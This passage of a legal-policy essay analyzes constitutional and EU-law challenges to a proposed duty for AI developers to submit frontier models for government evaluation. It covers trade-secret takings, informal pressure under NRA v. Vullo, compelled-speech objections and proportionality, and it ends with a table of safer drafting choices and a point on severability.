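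The Oregon drug case shows how hard it is to challenge a disclosure law before officials have revealed anything. Drug companies had claimed more than 10,500 trade secrets in their reports by December 2023, and the state had published none of them. Judge Koh rejected the industry's claim that any publication would be a taking, because courts have to weigh the economic damage, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action, and these vary from one secret to another. Judge Bea agreed with the result because Oregon had long allowed officials to reveal trade secrets in the public interest.

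xAI's property claim failed at the preliminary stage for a similar reason. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes Bernal's objection to the company's "generalized, abstract" account of what it was protecting. A developer that objected to an evaluation would probably have to identify a particular method or dataset that would lose its value.

Showing weights to evaluators in confidence is much safer than publishing them, because the company can still use them and keep them from rivals. The statute should say in advance that officials will publish findings about dangerous abilities but never weights or training methods. If Congress promised complete secrecy and officials then published the findings, the company would be in the position Monsanto was in between 1972 and 1978.

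### Pressure without legal power

Officials might ask a company to do something that no statute lets them order. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association said that Maria Vullo, New York's chief financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it because of its support for gun rights. She had allegedly told executives at Lloyd's that she would overlook unrelated violations if they helped. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this conduct, if true, violated the First Amendment, because officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it in order to punish or suppress someone's speech.

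Courts distinguish persuasion from a threat by considering the official's tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company felt threatened, and whether the official mentioned any consequences. These factors are mixed for the White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. The government had considerable power over OpenAI, as its directive against Anthropic had just shown. But the company was already cooperating, and no explicit threat has become public.

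A further problem for a developer is that *Vullo* protects only speech. If releasing a model is not speech, the developer would have to show that officials were really punishing it for its opinions, such as criticism of their policies, or make a different argument, for example that the officials had exceeded their statutory powers.

Winning a lawsuit may also achieve little. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages when the law was not clearly established at the time. Companies also don't often sue officials whose goodwill they need. A statute requiring officials to put in writing any request to delay a release would help by creating evidence, even if few developers ever used it.

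### The speech objection to compulsory voting

Americans who oppose compulsory voting rely on a different kind of speech claim. Andy Craig of the Cato Institute argues that taking part in an election expresses support for the electoral system, even if the voter spoils the ballot. He compares compulsory voting to the compulsory flag salute, which the Supreme Court struck down in *West Virginia v. Barnette* (1943) after Jehovah's Witnesses refused to let their children salute. Some Americans abstain from voting for religious reasons, and others because they reject the state's authority.

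Craig sees no good way to accommodate conscientious objectors. If anyone can claim an exemption, the law achieves little, but if officials decide which beliefs qualify, they end up judging people's consciences. *Compulsory Voting*, a 2025 article by the law student Kendell Oelschlaeger, relies on Craig for much of its constitutional argument and adds that abstaining can itself be a form of protest.

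Courts might not treat turning up to vote as speech. The flag salute made children declare their loyalty with a set gesture and words, while a voter who is required to turn up can still leave the ballot blank. In *Burdick v. Takushi* (1992), the Supreme Court upheld Hawaii's ban on write-in votes and said that elections exist to choose among candidates, not to give voters a general means of expression. But in *Kansas City v. Whipple* (1896), Missouri's Supreme Court struck down a $2.50 charge that Kansas City imposed on men who did not vote. No modern federal court has had to decide the question, because no state compels voting.

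*Barnette* gives little protection to a developer that only has to submit a model. Nobody would take the submission as a declaration of loyalty or of faith in the evaluator, and the company could still say publicly that it thinks the law is foolish. *Barnette* would apply more closely if the developer had to publish the government's view of its model as if it were its own. Congress can easily avoid that by attributing every finding to the evaluator.

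### Proportionality in the European Union

European courts would ask the more general question of whether the mandate is a justified limit on the freedom to conduct a business, which Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights recognizes and companies can claim directly. A law may limit this freedom if it leaves the essence of the freedom intact and is proportionate, meaning that it serves a legitimate aim, goes no further than necessary and imposes a burden in proportion to its benefit. In practice, the EU's Court of Justice gives legislators wide discretion. In *Sky Österreich* (2013), it upheld a rule that required a broadcaster with exclusive football rights to let rivals show short news extracts for no more than the cost of providing access.

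*Pillbox 38* (2016) comes much closer to a submission-only rule. An EU directive required makers of electronic cigarettes to notify national authorities six months before putting a product on sale and to supply data on its ingredients, emissions and toxicity, but it did not require them to obtain approval. A British seller challenged these rules and others in the directive, partly under Article 16. The Court upheld them, reasoning that legislators could act on potential health risks before scientists had settled how serious they were.

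Six months would be a very long wait for a frontier model, so the case does not prove that every delay is acceptable. A developer could argue that a month of testing is enough or that in-house evaluation would work equally well. The AI Act is easier to defend because it already relies mainly on in-house evaluation. A European judge could weigh the burden of delay directly against the benefit, because the same test covers both. An American judge might never reach that question if the case depended on whether a risk report is fact or opinion.

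### Drafting for the courts

These cases suggest how to write each part of the duty so that it is fairly safe from constitutional challenge, but each part still raises at least one question that courts have not settled.

| Part of the duty | Safest design | Unsettled question |
|---|---|---|
| Submitting the model | Test for specific severe dangers, never for political views | Does handing over weights involve speech at all? |
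| Publishing findings | CAISI publishes them under its own name | Are findings about danger to outsiders commercial speech? |
| Explaining the response | The developer says what it changed and why, with no compulsory forecast | Are its reasons facts about a product or opinions on a contested issue? |
| Waiting to release | A short, fixed period, after which release is lawful | Is releasing a model, or its weights, speech? |
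| Inspection | Specific written requests, with access to a judge before any penalty | Is frontier AI a closely regulated industry? |
| Trade secrets | Advance notice of what officials may publish, and secrecy for weights and methods | Is permission to release a model a benefit that justifies disclosure? |
| Informal pressure | Written requests that cite a legal power | Does *Vullo* protect a developer asked to delay a model? |

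A mandate that does not require a forecast from the developer is legally safer but can be less informative. It omits the requirement most likely to fail in court, but someone else then has to tell the public what the test results mean. A government evaluator can do that, since the First Amendment does not stop the government from publishing its own opinion of a model.

Congress should also say whether the rest of the statute survives if a court strikes down one part. In the climate case, the Ninth Circuit sent that question back to the trial judge. If he decides that the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions cannot be separated from the rest of the law, California could lose the emissions reports the appeals court just allowed. With a clear severability clause, an AI statute could lose its publication duty and still require developers to submit their models.
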